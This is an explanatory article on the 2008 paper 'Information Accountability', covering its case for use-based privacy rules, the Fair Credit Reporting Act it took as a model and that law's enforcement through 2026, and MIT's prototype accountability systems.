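# The 2008 paper "Information Accountability" and its influence

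## What the 2008 paper argued

*Information Accountability*, by Daniel Weitzner, Harold Abelson, Tim Berners-Lee, Joan Feigenbaum, James Hendler and Gerald Jay Sussman, appeared in June 2008 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It argued that policy on privacy, copyright and surveillance relied too heavily on keeping information from people. The usual way to do this is access control, which means deciding in advance who may see or obtain information. The paper argued that society should rely more on making the use of information visible so that people who misuse it can be held responsible, an approach it called information accountability.

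Weitzner had co-founded the Decentralized Information Group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and directed policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium, the Web's standards body. Berners-Lee had proposed the Web in 1989, as Bryant (2020) recounts in *What the Web Has Wrought*. The other four were computer scientists: Abelson and Sussman at MIT, Feigenbaum at Yale and Hendler at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. An MIT technical report, also titled *Information Accountability*, came first, in June 2007. In its abstract, Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2007) complained that an "access restriction perspective" had dominated debates over online privacy and copyright.

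### Privacy as control over release

That perspective owes much to Alan Westin, whose book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as a claim to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about oneself, a claim that groups and institutions have as well as individuals. Austin (2019), in *Re-Reading Westin*, still called the book foundational to the field. When the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, brought it back into print in 2014, the legal scholar Fred Cate wrote in a foreword that almost all data-protection laws since 1967 had reflected it.

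Computer scientists worked with a similar idea. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described privacy as the ability to determine "whether, when, and to whom" personal information is released, and referred readers to Westin for a fuller discussion. They wrote about mechanisms that help achieve it, such as passwords, encryption and lists of the people authorized to open each file. The 2008 paper does not cite them, but Weitzner's talks from the period do. In one talk, *Access Control Considered Harmful*, Weitzner (2007) put their definition on a slide headed "What Privacy Isn't".

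Saltzer and Schroeder described a kind of protection they called "putting strings on information", which is control that continues after the information is released. For instance, a taxpayer who gives income figures to a tax adviser wants some constraint that stops the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They reported that such systems were rare and incomplete in 1975. In a footnote, they conceded that an authorized program can always copy data to a place where other people may read it, and gave this as part of the reason for stressing the direct accountability of each user. The people who built access control therefore already knew about the weakness that "Information Accountability" criticized. The 2008 paper argued that it had since become easier for anyone to store, move, combine and analyse information.

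### The case against containment

"Information Accountability" first argues that a company can guard its own record of a fact perfectly and still protect nobody if the same fact appears elsewhere on the Web or if an outsider can infer it from public data. Weitzner and colleagues called the habit of trying to contain information and then lamenting its escape "hide-it-or-lose-it."

"Information Accountability" argued that asking people for consent does not solve this problem. Its example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for letting people choose how websites collect their data. Fully implemented, P3P would let users decide on every request for personal information from any business or agency. The paper argued that the number and detail of these decisions would overwhelm people, especially if each decision had to cover every future use by the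 collector and third parties. Slides from June 2006 by the group at MIT CSAIL described the underlying trade-off: if the law defines purposes narrowly, people must spend a great deal of time on many choices, but broader definitions leave them with few choices that protect them less.

Finally, "Information Accountability" uses a story to show where the harm occurs. Alice has a three-year-old with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the Web and joins support groups and chat rooms for parents. Then she applies for a job and the employer turns her down. She suspects that a background check picked up her online activity and marked her as likely to bring high family health costs.

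Weitzner and colleagues thought that the employer's decision harmed Alice and that the disclosures did not. In their view, a regime of information hiding would focus on the wrong questions: whether the bookseller had promised confidentiality, whether AOL had promised to keep her searches private, and whether the chat service had kept out lurkers. Under such a regime, Alice might even be blamed for not reading their privacy policies. She may well want others to know her as someone with an interest in the illness, and if she must hide it to stay employable, she loses some of her freedom of association. She needs a use-based rule, which governs what an employer may do with such information however the employer came by it.

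The example favours the paper's conclusion because Alice does not mind others knowing about her situation. Many people in her position would mind, and disclosure to neighbours or relatives would harm them even if no employer ever acted on it. Weitzner acknowledged this in *Beyond Secrecy*, a talk for a November 2007 workshop, when he remarked that nobody wants their financial records or sensitive health information spilled across the Web (Weitzner 2007). The example shows that secrecy is a poor remedy for discrimination, but not that preventing discrimination is the only purpose of secrecy.

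"Information Accountability" then applied the argument to copyright, where the usual form of access control is digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts the copying or playing of a file. Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, wrote in early 2007 that DRM had not worked and probably never would, and Apple soon began to sell unrestricted music at a higher price. These tracks carried the buyer's name and other identifying details, so a buyer who shared a song with "a hundred million closest friends", as the paper put it, could be traced. The paper described this as a basic form of information accountability. It is basic because the name in a file identifies who bought it but not who copied it. The paper also pointed to Creative Commons licences, which state what people may do with a work and leave enforcement until after the work has been used.

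Their third case was the screening of airline passengers. They argued that limits on access do little here because so much of the data governments mine is publicly available. The public may accept that security agencies search widely for signs of terrorism, yet object when police apply the same data and tools to ordinary domestic crime. Only a rule about use can separate the two uses, since the information and the people looking at it may be the same. They cited no survey for their claims about what the public accepts, but their point about rules on use holds without one.

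### The definition and the three features

Under information accountability, as Weitzner and colleagues defined it, the use of information should be visible enough for others to judge whether each use is "appropriate under a given set of rules", and the system should let them hold anyone who misuses it, whether a person or an organisation, to account. They added that visibility alone does not guarantee compliance. They modeled their approach on ordinary law, where most people follow most rules most of the time although nothing physically stops them from breaking one, and when somebody does, others look back through the records. Their main legal precedent was the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs how credit bureaus' files may be used.

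A system of this kind needs three technical features, one of which is the policy-aware transaction log. A transaction log records who used which data, when and for what stated purpose. It is policy-aware if it contains the information a checker needs to apply the rules. Weitzner expected such logs to resemble ordinary database logs at first, but also to record how the information was used, which rules were known to apply to it, and its provenance (where it came from and what was done to it). Because the Web has no centre, each endpoint (each organisation's own system) must keep its own log.

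Logs from many organisations are of little use for this purpose unless the rules exist in a form that computers can apply to all of them. "Information Accountability" therefore proposed a policy-language framework, a common way of writing laws and usage rules in formal notation. The framework would use techniques from the Semantic Web, a set of standards for publishing data with machine-readable meaning. The paper predicted that communities would develop shared vocabularies from the bottom up, and argued that perfect agreement was unnecessary because human societies also live with overlapping and contradictory rules.

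Policy-reasoning tools then compare the logged events with the rules. A policy reasoner should be able to determine whether someone may use a piece of data for a given purpose, and whether a chain of inferences is permissible given where the data came from. "Information Accountability" suggested placing "accountability appliances" in front of data sources to mediate access, keep provenance records and transfer logs, and present the reasoning in a form people can read.

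In Alice's case, a rule might forbid employers to use information about a child's health in hiring. The bookseller's log would record the sale of her purchase history to a background-check firm. The firm's log would record that it derived a "high risk" mark from that history, and the employer's log would record that a recruiter consulted the mark on the day the employer rejected her. The reasoner would trace the mark back to the health information and report a use that breaks the rule.

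"Information Accountability" ends by rewording Westin's 1967 definition of privacy. It replaces information "communicated to others" with information "used lawfully and appropriately by others" and leaves the rest almost unchanged. This is less of a break than it looks, because Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, had already restated the old definition and added that the claim also involves "what uses will be made of it by others". The new wording also fits poorly with the paper's argument. Individuals still "determine for themselves" how others use information about them, although the paper's complaint about P3P was that individuals cannot manage so many decisions, and although legislatures and courts decide what is lawful.

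### Dishonest logs, sensitive logs and being watched

Alice's case can be reconstructed only if the employer records what the recruiter did, and an employer who knows that the use is illegal has a strong reason not to. Weitzner and colleagues made each endpoint responsible for its own log and did not discuss what happens if that log is false or incomplete. Logs further up the chain might help, since the background-check firm has less to hide, but they help much less if the recruiter typed Alice's name into a search engine. Even an accurate log shows only that the recruiter opened a file, so the recruiter can always give another reason for the refusal.

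Weitzner and his group had partial answers. Weitzner wanted to use cryptography to make audit logs immutable, which stops an employer from altering an entry later but cannot supply an entry that nobody made. The 2006 slides from MIT CSAIL contain a better remedy, a proposed legal requirement that in sensitive situations whoever takes an adverse action must attach proof that the use of data behind it was permissible. This would shift the burden of proof from Alice to the employer, who could not meet it without a log. Software alone does not provide this remedy. In *Architecture of Accountable Systems*, presented in Bergen that August, Weitzner (2008) called technical tools "necessary but not sufficient" and cited P3P as an example.

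Whether deterrence works on people is also an empirical question. "Information Accountability" said that we follow rules because we know them and know that violations have consequences. The group's next research project, which the US National Science Foundation funded from October 2008, set out to test a version of this claim. According to the abstract on CPS-VO's *Theory and Practice of Accountable Systems* page, the "key hypothesis to be tested" was that people comply more when they believe others will notice a violation. The project was also to find out how attackers might manipulate accountable systems. The project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes working software and workshops with lawyers and regulators, but no measurement of whether people complied more.

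The logs also create a privacy risk. A record that proves misuse of Alice's book purchases has to identify Alice and reveal something about the purchases. Across all the organisations that handle her data, such logs add up to a new body of sensitive information that also needs protecting. "Information Accountability" acknowledged the paradox of protecting privacy through more transparency, and accepted that accountability means "retaining the data that is necessary" to hold users of data responsible. Three years later, some of the same researchers were blunter. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, said that nobody wants "every mouse click recorded and examined" for compliance with a privacy policy, and that it was unclear how else to prove compliance. The problem is most serious in cases like the music tracks, where the logs monitor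 members of the public rather than a company or an agency.

"Information Accountability" itself describes the harm of being watched. People who fear observation "at every turn", Weitzner and colleagues wrote, may avoid controversial reading or keep away from certain communities. They change their behaviour before anyone has misused information, so a log would show no violation. Rules on how information is used can reassure people only if they trust whoever enforces them. Sometimes the enforcer has no power over those who might misuse the information, as in a case that Weitzner took from his colleague Deirdre Mulligan at Berkeley. A computer-vision experiment on the Berkeley campus recorded female Iranian students protesting against human rights violations in Iran, and the researchers put the images on the project's public website. The students were safe in California, but many of their relatives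 were still in Iran. No American rule on the use of images would have restrained the Iranian government, and the remedy was to take the pictures down. Weitzner concluded that the ability to go unrecorded can be vital.

### Replacement or complement

The authors' statements differ on whether accountability should replace access control. The 2007 abstract by Weitzner and colleagues proposes systems oriented toward accountability "rather than information security and access restriction". The talk *Access Control Considered Harmful* dates from the same month. The 2008 paper presents accountability "as an alternative" to hiding information, and its summary line says access control and encryption are "no longer capable of protecting privacy".

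Other passages in the paper are more modest. Weitzner and colleagues objected to "excessive reliance" on secrecy and up-front control. They wanted accountability to become "a primary means" of governing information, which leaves room for others, and wrote that restricting the flow of information "alone" could not achieve policy goals. For passenger data, they asked for rules on use "in addition to simple access and collection limitations". The appliances they proposed would mediate users' access to data, which is itself a form of access control.

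Weitzner's other statements from the time agree with the modest reading. *Beyond Secrecy*, written between the technical report and the published paper, says that access control "will remain vital to privacy protection". The architecture Weitzner presented in Bergen includes access control, and a page by Weitzner (2008) on the group's research lists "policy aware access control" as an area of work.

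In February 2013, Daniela Miao, writing for the Decentralized Information Group at MIT CSAIL, said the group proposed accountability "as a complement, instead of an alternative, to access control". Miao compared it to parking rules, which most drivers obey with no officer in sight because violators are fined, and expected organisations to phase in the components alongside their existing access controls. The 2008 authors had used the word "alternative", so this reads as a correction, but an incomplete one, since the same page still refers to systems oriented toward accountability "instead of information security and access control". On balance, the authors meant to add to access control from the start, as the Iranian case alone would have ruled out replacing it, and they used the language of replacement to draw attention to a neglected idea.

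### Deterrence, and the order of events

In their 2011 paper acknowledging the problem with logs, Feigenbaum, Hendler, Weitzner, Aaron Jaggard and Rebecca Wright also reconsidered what accountability means. They started from cases in which prevention fails for reasons other than copying. A scholar has to read an article before knowing whether quoting it would be fair use. A doctor facing an emergency may need the records of another practice's patient, and it is better to give the doctor access, log the stated reason and audit it later than to refuse.

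They took their definition from a formal model that Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright had just developed in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (2011). An entity is accountable with respect to a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some positive probability that it is, or could be, punished. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than without the violation. To make this precise, the model treats events as a sequence and gives each participant a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a sequence is for that participant. If *s* is what happened, including the penalty, and *s′* is the same history without the violation and everything it caused, the violator has been punished only if *u*(*s*) < *u*(*s′*). The violation must also have caused the penalty.

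Feigenbaum and colleagues illustrated the comparison with Bob, who steals a rare book, crashes his car, sells the book for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. The crash and the prize appear in both histories and cancel out, so a loss that merely happens to follow the theft does not count as punishment, however large. If only money matters to Bob, a fine must exceed $5,000 to punish him in this sense. A fine of $3,000 would still leave him $2,000 ahead.

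The model also covers punishment that nobody imposes. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. A bidder who goes higher may win and overpay, and one who goes lower may miss a good purchase, so breaking the policy lowers the bidder's expected gain. No judge is involved, and the other participants never learn of the violation. The bidders are accountable under the 2011 definition but not under the 2008 definition, because nothing about their conduct has become visible.

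This is why the authors asked whether "deterrence", a word used by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, might be the better general term. They noted that in ordinary speech accountability suggests formal judgment and the loss of anonymity, and that people who expect those things might resist systems that require neither. They put the question to other security researchers without answering it. The broader concept may not help Alice much. An employer whom the law might punish for one in a thousand violations satisfies the definition, and she may never learn of a violation. The authors also cited a warning from Sloan and Warner, two scholars who had studied how the model applied to privacy, that social and legal incentives to maintain accountable systems were inadequate.

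In *Accountability in Computing*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2020) kept the word "accountability" and sorted its meanings by time. Their scale runs from prevention, through the violation, to detection, evidence, judgment or blame, and punishment. Researchers often use the word for different points on this scale. For instance, some electronic cash protocols stop at evidence or a verdict, while the 2011 model is about punishment. "Information Accountability" proposed features that fall mostly in the middle of the scale, with logs that preserve evidence and reasoners that detect violations and help someone judge them, and it left punishment to the law.

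Feigenbaum and colleagues took the term "accountable systems" from the 2008 paper and read the paper as a proposal to supplement prevention. They also identified a drawback that the paper did not discuss. The experimental systems that the Decentralized Information Group later built require every participant to have a lasting identity, known to whoever holds that participant to account, so nobody can take part anonymously. Other researchers had designed systems in which participants stay anonymous unless they break the rules.

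## The credit reporting law the paper took as its model

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) was the paper's only large working example of a use-based rule. It regulates credit bureaus, which gather records of how people repay their debts and sell reports on them to lenders and others. According to *Information Accountability*, the law protects privacy "not by limiting the collection of data" but through strict rules on use, and it had been a success for 40 years. The paper cited the statute but no evidence of how well it had worked.

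### What the statute provides

The law centres on a list of permitted purposes in section 1681b of title 15 of the US Code. Credit bureaus may supply reports "under the following circumstances and no other" (Justia, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, 2020). The paper named only credit and employment, but the list also includes insurance, court orders and a general category for businesses with a legitimate need for a report in a transaction the consumer started. Landlords use this last category to screen tenants.

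"Information Accountability" also states that nobody may use the information for marketing, which is only partly true. Trans Union, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus, once sold lists of consumers for targeted marketing and argued that the First Amendment protected the sales. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2001. But the statute allows "prescreening". A credit bureau may give lenders and insurers the names of people who never applied to them if each person receives a "firm offer" and can opt out of the lists, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Limited Credit-related Purposes for which Reports are Available*. Credit bureaus also sell "trigger leads", which alert rival lenders when somebody applies for a mortgage. Congress has since restricted these sales, but they continue, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Mortgage Trigger Leads After HPPA* (2026).

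The law also limits collection more than the paper suggested. Before 1970, investigators for credit bureaus gathered rumours about people's drinking, sexual orientation and unmarried partners, and sometimes made them up. In a 2013 essay, *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, the Berkeley legal scholar Chris Jay Hoofnagle explained how the law discouraged this. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and must delete any disputed item that they cannot verify. Since nobody can verify gossip, the bureaus gathered less of it. The law therefore combines rules on use with an indirect limit on collection.

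### One refused applicant

Suppose a bank refuses a man a car loan because his credit report shows somebody else's unpaid debt. The bank must tell him that a report contributed to the refusal, name the credit bureau that supplied it, and explain that he may get a free copy and dispute errors. "Information Accountability" described a stronger duty, under which the bank must justify its decision by citing the specific data in the report. The FCRA requires the bank to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors behind the score, but not the entries that led to the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles him to the bank's main reasons, but these can be as brief as "delinquent credit obligations".

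If the bank sends no notice, the consumer may never learn that a credit report played a part in its decision. Most federal courts have held that consumers cannot sue over a missing notice, because a 2003 law left enforcement to government agencies.

If he receives the notice, he asks for his file. It shows the debt and lists who has recently obtained his report. That list is the closest thing in the law to the paper's transaction log, though it does not show what the bank did with the report. He may have trouble reaching the credit bureau. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued all three nationwide credit bureaus for not answering their phones. By Hoofnagle's account, Experian and Trans Union had missed more than a million calls. Equifax paid a fine and had to pay again a year later for the same failure.

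He then disputes the debt. The credit bureau has 30 days to investigate, and usually asks the company that reported the debt whether it is correct. If that company has confused the two men in its own records, it will confirm the mistake. Even if the bureau corrects the error, it may return. Trans Union repeatedly merged Judy Thomas's file with that of Judith Upton, whose Social Security number differed from hers by one digit.

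As a last resort he can sue, but to win he must prove more than an error. He must show that the credit bureau's procedures or its investigation were unreasonable. If the bureau was negligent, he recovers his legal costs and whatever losses he can prove. If it broke the law wilfully, a court may award him $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss, and punitive damages as well. The paper calls the penalties "stiff", which is true only in the wilful cases. Even if he wins, the bank does not have to reconsider the loan.

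If every entry in the report is correct but the bank's scoring model gives too much weight to one late payment, the applicant has nothing to dispute, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the data in a report and not the model that turns the data into a score or a decision. "Information Accountability" noted that analysis for credit scoring is "essentially unconstrained". Other laws forbid discrimination in lending but do not require a model to weigh the data sensibly. A 2020 House bill would have given regulators authority over scoring algorithms, and Americans for Financial Reform's *Statement for the Record* (2026) urged Congress to revive it.

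### Errors and complaints

The best-known measurement of credit report errors comes from a study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped about 1,000 people check almost 3,000 reports from the three nationwide credit bureaus. The participants disputed the errors they found, and the researchers compared their credit scores before and after the corrections. According to Hoofnagle, 26 percent had errors serious enough to affect their scores, and 5 percent could get cheaper credit once the errors were corrected. The 26 percent includes everyone who found and disputed such an error, whether or not a credit bureau then changed their report. Bureaus made changes for about one in five participants, the figure that 38 consumer groups used in a letter on the site of Check My Ads (2026).

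The 5 percent figure is approximate because it is based on about 50 people, but even a slightly lower rate would affect millions of Americans. People had been entitled to correct such errors for four decades. But the study measured the accuracy of reports, not their misuse. A lender who refuses somebody because of a false entry is using the report for a permitted purpose, so rules about use don't forbid the refusal.

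Complaints have since risen steeply. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, more than 37 times the number in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). These made up 88 percent of all the complaints it received. The most common complaint was incorrect information, followed by improper use of reports. People who complained of improper use often did not recognise a company that had obtained their report, or objected to anyone compiling the information at all.

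These figures do not measure errors, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair firms and to AI agents that submit duplicate or spurious complaints. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints on suspicion of fraud, and a single credit bureau returned more than 90 percent of those. Still, companies reported some remedy that involved no payment, such as a corrected entry, in 40 percent of the credit reporting complaints they received, or about 2.1 million. Some companies may have deleted accurate entries to avoid a dispute, but spam is unlikely to account for most of these complaints.

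Another official report, the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), covers people who had already used the law's dispute process. About 90 percent of the people who complained about a credit bureau from January 2024 to June 2025 said they had first tried to resolve the problem with it. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute in almost every case, Equifax in about 37 percent of cases, and TransUnion in about 30 percent. The three companies hold similar files on much the same population, so the differences probably reflect how each company keeps or reads its records. Disagreement over whether someone filed a dispute is a problem for information accountability.

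### Enforcement in 2026

The CFPB now directs people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency. It has also proposed to cut its complaint-handling staff by 40 percent from early 2025 levels, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Court filings and official notices show that the CFPB also dropped a case against TransUnion over deceptive subscription sales in February 2025 and, in May, withdrew a proposed rule that would have brought many data brokers under the FCRA, though it did sue Experian in early 2025, accusing it of sham investigations of errors. In *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expected no new federal enforcement in this field except over the data that lenders and others supply to credit bureaus.

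Congress is considering weaker penalties as well. On June 30, 2026, the House Committee on Financial Services approved H.R. 5775, the FCRA Liability Harmonization Act. The sponsor's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5775* (Barry Loudermilk, 2026), would abolish punitive damages and limit costs and lawyers' fees in individual suits to $100,000 or 40 percent of the damages, whichever is less. Someone who won $2,000 from a credit bureau could recover at most $800 for legal costs, and few lawyers would take the case on those terms.

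In class actions, everyone affected would share at most $500,000 or 1 percent of the company's net worth, whichever is less. A million people would get at most 50 cents each, whereas current law sets a minimum of $100 per person for wilful violations. If a violation had earned a credit bureau several million dollars, the bureau would still profit after paying the capped amount, so a class action could not punish it in the sense of the 2011 model.

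Supporters say the bill would bring the FCRA into line with other consumer laws, an argument that appears in *House Committee Advances FCRA Liability Harmonization Legislation* (2026), a statement by the used-car dealers' association NIADA. The federal debt collection law has a similar cap, but it lets people recover their proven losses on top of the capped amount. Loudermilk's cap would limit recovery for those losses too.

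### Regulating use or collection

In his 2013 essay, Hoofnagle concluded that the FCRA had brought more transparency and due process but not adequate accountability, and he blamed incentives. Credit bureaus' customers are lenders, and the people in the files cannot take their business elsewhere, so a bureau gains little by treating those people well. When Congress required free credit reports, Experian drew people to a similarly named website that sold credit monitoring. The law also shields compliant bureaus from defamation suits, which removes one source of pressure on them.

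Hoofnagle found violations of the use rules too. In 2012 Equifax and some of its customers paid $1.6 million to settle FTC charges over data about people who were late on their mortgages. According to the FTC, Equifax had sold the data to a company that resold it to others for marketing to people in financial distress. Hoofnagle was responding to a World Economic Forum report in favor of focusing regulation on the use of data. He did not mention the 2008 paper, but his evidence is relevant to it because it concerns the law the paper took as its model.

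Hoofnagle returned to the subject in *Comments on PCAST Report* (2014), a letter to the US Commerce Department. He had learned from his experience of privacy lawsuits that companies often cannot identify which employees had access to customer data, and so cannot tell how anyone used it. This is a reason not to rely on use-based rules as they stand, but it supports the case "Information Accountability" makes for transaction logs, which the FCRA does not require companies that buy reports to keep.

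A different objection is that collection does harm even if nobody breaks a rule about use. In *Why Collection Matters* (2013), Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans of the Center for Democracy & Technology listed five dangers that arise once a company holds personal data: outsiders may steal it, employees may snoop through it, the company may find new uses for it, governments may demand it, and people who know they are being watched may speak and act less freely. They argued that internal controls can fully solve only the problem of new uses, because only that decision belongs to the company. Even then, a later owner may decide differently. The 2017 theft from Equifax of data on about 147 million Americans fits their argument, since the thieves had no reason to obey rules about permitted purposes. Brookman and Hans argued that the interest in limiting collection deserves weight, not that it should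 always prevail.

The best reply to Hoofnagle is that he showed weak enforcement of the FCRA, not a flaw in regulating use. Unanswered phones and careless investigations violate duties that a determined regulator could enforce. When the FTC pursued Trans Union over its marketing lists, the use restriction survived a First Amendment challenge. Hoofnagle also did not have a comparison with a country that had limited collection instead. He agreed that credit reports help people borrow from lenders who do not know them and shift lenders' attention from moral judgments to financial risk. A strict limit on collection would endanger some of these benefits.

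Limits on collection also have problems, especially if they depend on consent. In a 2013 volume from the Future of Privacy Forum, Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene argued that people make poor choices about their data in the brief moment they spend deciding. They added that valuable uses are sometimes hard to foresee when a company collects the data.

The reply about enforcement is only partly convincing. Limits on collection need enforcement too, but a company cannot misuse data it never gathered, even if enforcement later weakens. A limit on use protects people only while somebody enforces it, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show how quickly enforcement can change. The FCRA's record supports limiting both collection and use, and does not support the paper's description of the law as a success.

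### US privacy policy from 2012 to 2014

The same dispute arose in federal policy. In February 2012 the White House published *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, a blueprint for a privacy law, while Weitzner was a deputy chief technology officer there. The blueprint's principles included accountability, but also "focused collection", meaning reasonable limits on what companies gather and keep. Weitzner's job makes it plausible that the 2008 paper had some influence, but the accountability principle is weak evidence of that, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had included accountability in its privacy guidelines in 1980. Congress never passed the proposed law.

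In May 2014 a report on big data by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology went further in the paper's direction, advising policymakers to pay more attention to how people actually use data and less to its collection and analysis. The World Economic Forum had already made a similar case, so the resemblance alone does not show that the advisers took the idea from the paper. Hoofnagle objected that the report did not count analysis as a use, which would give companies a new defence. He cited Edward Snowden's allegation that National Security Agency employees passed around sexually explicit pictures that the agency had intercepted, and asked whether the invasion of privacy is any smaller if only decisions count as uses.

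## The prototypes built at MIT

Before "Information Accountability" appeared, researchers at MIT had begun building the logs, policy language and reasoners it called for. Most worked in the Decentralized Information Group (DIG), which Berners-Lee and Weitzner led at first. Abelson and Sussman were also members, according to MIT CSAIL's *Decentralized Information Group* (2007). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work from 2004, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did so from 2007, according to Weitzner's *Accountable Systems Research Project* (2008). The Department of Homeland Security later paid for projects on information sharing.

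By April 2017 Berners-Lee and Lalana Kagal led the group. The first project then listed on its MIT CSAIL page was Solid, a set of conventions for Web applications that let people keep possession of their own data. That aim is closer to the older idea of privacy as control than to information accountability. The group still exists, and in July 2025 its subjects included decentralized AI, privacy and regulatory compliance, according to MIT CSAIL's *Decentralized Information Group*. Berners-Lee is now a professor emeritus and chief technology officer of Inrupt, a company that grew out of the group's research, according to a notice for MIT's *CSAIL Forum hosted by Daniela Rus* (2025).

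### John Doe and the watch list

The group's first large project on accountability was the Transparent Accountable Data Mining Initiative (TAMI), which began in 2005. *Transparent Accountable Data Mining*, a 2006 paper by Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, proposed a system for checking how government agencies use personal data and explained it using the example of a fictional airline passenger.

John Doe flies from New York to Chicago in June 2004. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is testing a new screening program, later checks his booking against a list of suspected terrorists and finds a match. Doe may be the man on the list, or he may only share his name and birth date. Because of a clerical error, the booking has no street address, and a commercial data company supplies several for people called John Doe. A TSA employee alerts the Joint Terrorism Task Force in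 New York. Its agents investigate a John Doe on Main Street and find no link to terrorism, but a state website shows that he owes a large sum in child support. Failure to pay can be a federal crime, so the agents obtain a warrant and arrest him.

Weitzner and colleagues identified three kinds of rule violation in this story:

- Acting on a false fact: the passenger did not live on Main Street.
- Improper sharing: the TSA could pass on data about a person only if it reasonably believed that the person had a connection to terrorism.
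- Improper use: the task force took data that the government had collected to find terrorists and used it in an ordinary criminal case.

They thought that existing audit tools could deal with false facts and improper sharing. Improper use is harder to deal with because it happens only when somebody acts on the data, perhaps long after it was collected. The debt may be real and the task force may hold the data lawfully, but the rules forbid using it to justify the arrest.

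The design has three parts. An inference engine draws conclusions from the data, such as a match between a passenger and a watch list, and compares events with the rules. A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each conclusion, including the facts it depends on and where they came from. Before an agency takes a critical step, such as sharing a file or arresting someone, a proof generator tries to prove that the facts support the step and that the rules allow it.

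In Doe's case, the stored reasons would show that the suspicion depended on an address. An official could ask him for proof of his address, without disclosing the one on file, and let him go when the two did not match. This remedy assumes that Doe is still at the checkpoint, but in the story he took the flight long before. When the TSA employee tried to send the file to the task force, the system would search for evidence connecting Doe with terrorism and, if it found none, warn the employee or block the transfer. Before the arrest, the proof generator would find no rule that allows passenger data to be used in a child-support case.

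Blocking a transfer is a form of access control, so the group was combining the two approaches two years before the 2008 paper. The example also depends on whether the TSA employee's match on name and birth date amounts to a reasonable belief, which software cannot easily judge.

Little of this existed in 2006. The group had written a fictional transaction log in a format that the Justice Department and Homeland Security had developed, and had converted it for the Semantic Web. It had also run one small rule on a few invented facts with an inference engine called cwm. It still planned to add the truth maintenance system to store its proofs. To judge whether the TSA could share Doe's file, the group also needed a coded version of the Privacy Act, the law on federal agencies' records. It had only started coding the act, which contains more than 20 rules about what agencies may collect and must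 disclose.

### A statute turned into code

The rule the group did run came from the child-support law in Doe's story. Weitzner and colleagues printed the relevant part of the statute, their code and their sample facts close together, but the three are inconsistent.

| Condition | Statute | Code | Sample case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The debtor "willfully" fails to pay | No test | No information |
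| Residence | The child lives in another state | Debtor and child live in different states | New York and Massachusetts |
| Size or age of debt | More than $5,000, or unpaid for over a year | More than $1,000 | $1,500, age unknown |

The code labels anyone who meets its conditions a "DeadbeatDad", including Joe, the debtor in the sample. The group correctly reported that the rule had run successfully, but the data don't support its legal conclusion about Joe. His debt is too small to count unless it is more than a year old, and nothing in the data shows that he withheld the money willfully. The code would also miss a parent who had broken the law by willfully leaving a $900 debt unpaid for three years.

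The $1,000 threshold may have been a placeholder, and a programmer could correct it and add a test for the age of the debt in a few minutes. Willfulness is harder to test for because no payment record contains it. A judge or jury has to infer it from evidence, and until then the software can only omit the condition or rely on someone's opinion.

A stored justification would correctly show that $1,500 is more than $1,000 and that New York is not Massachusetts, but it would not reveal that the threshold was wrong. Someone would have to compare the code with the statute to notice that, and organisations that borrow coded rules from a shared library may never do so.

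The group had picked an easy law, which was short and which it described as close to mathematical logic. In the same paper, it criticised a rival approach that uses mathematics to limit how much a database query can reveal. One objection, which also applies to the group's own coded rules, was that privacy laws often depend on judging whether some facts "reasonably" justify access to others, and a computable definition cannot always capture that judgment.

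### AIR and the fusion centers

In 2008 Kagal, Chris Hanson and Weitzner published a policy language called AIR, short for Accountability in RDF. RDF, the Semantic Web's format for facts, divides each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this transfer", "compliant with" and "the Privacy Act".

An AIR policy is a set of rules, each with a pattern of facts that the reasoner compares with an entry in a transaction log. If the facts fit the pattern, the reasoner adds the rule's conclusion, such as "compliant", or goes on to another rule. If they do not fit, the rule can prescribe a different conclusion, such as "non-compliant". The reasoner's truth maintenance system records the facts and rules behind each conclusion. Policy authors can tailor the explanations that users see, according to MIT CSAIL's *Overview of AIR 2.0*.

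The most developed test of AIR involved fusion centers, offices where state and federal agencies work together on terrorism, crime and emergencies. K. Krasnow Waterman, a lawyer who had been chief information officer of a federal task force after the September 11 attacks, built a prototype with the doctoral student Samuel Wang. They presented it at a conference in November 2010. The journal version, *Prototyping Fusion Center Information Sharing* (Waterman and Wang, 2011), describes software that shows an official whether a colleague elsewhere may receive a particular document. Each organisation keeps its own staff profiles, documents and coded rules, and the software collects what it needs from their servers.

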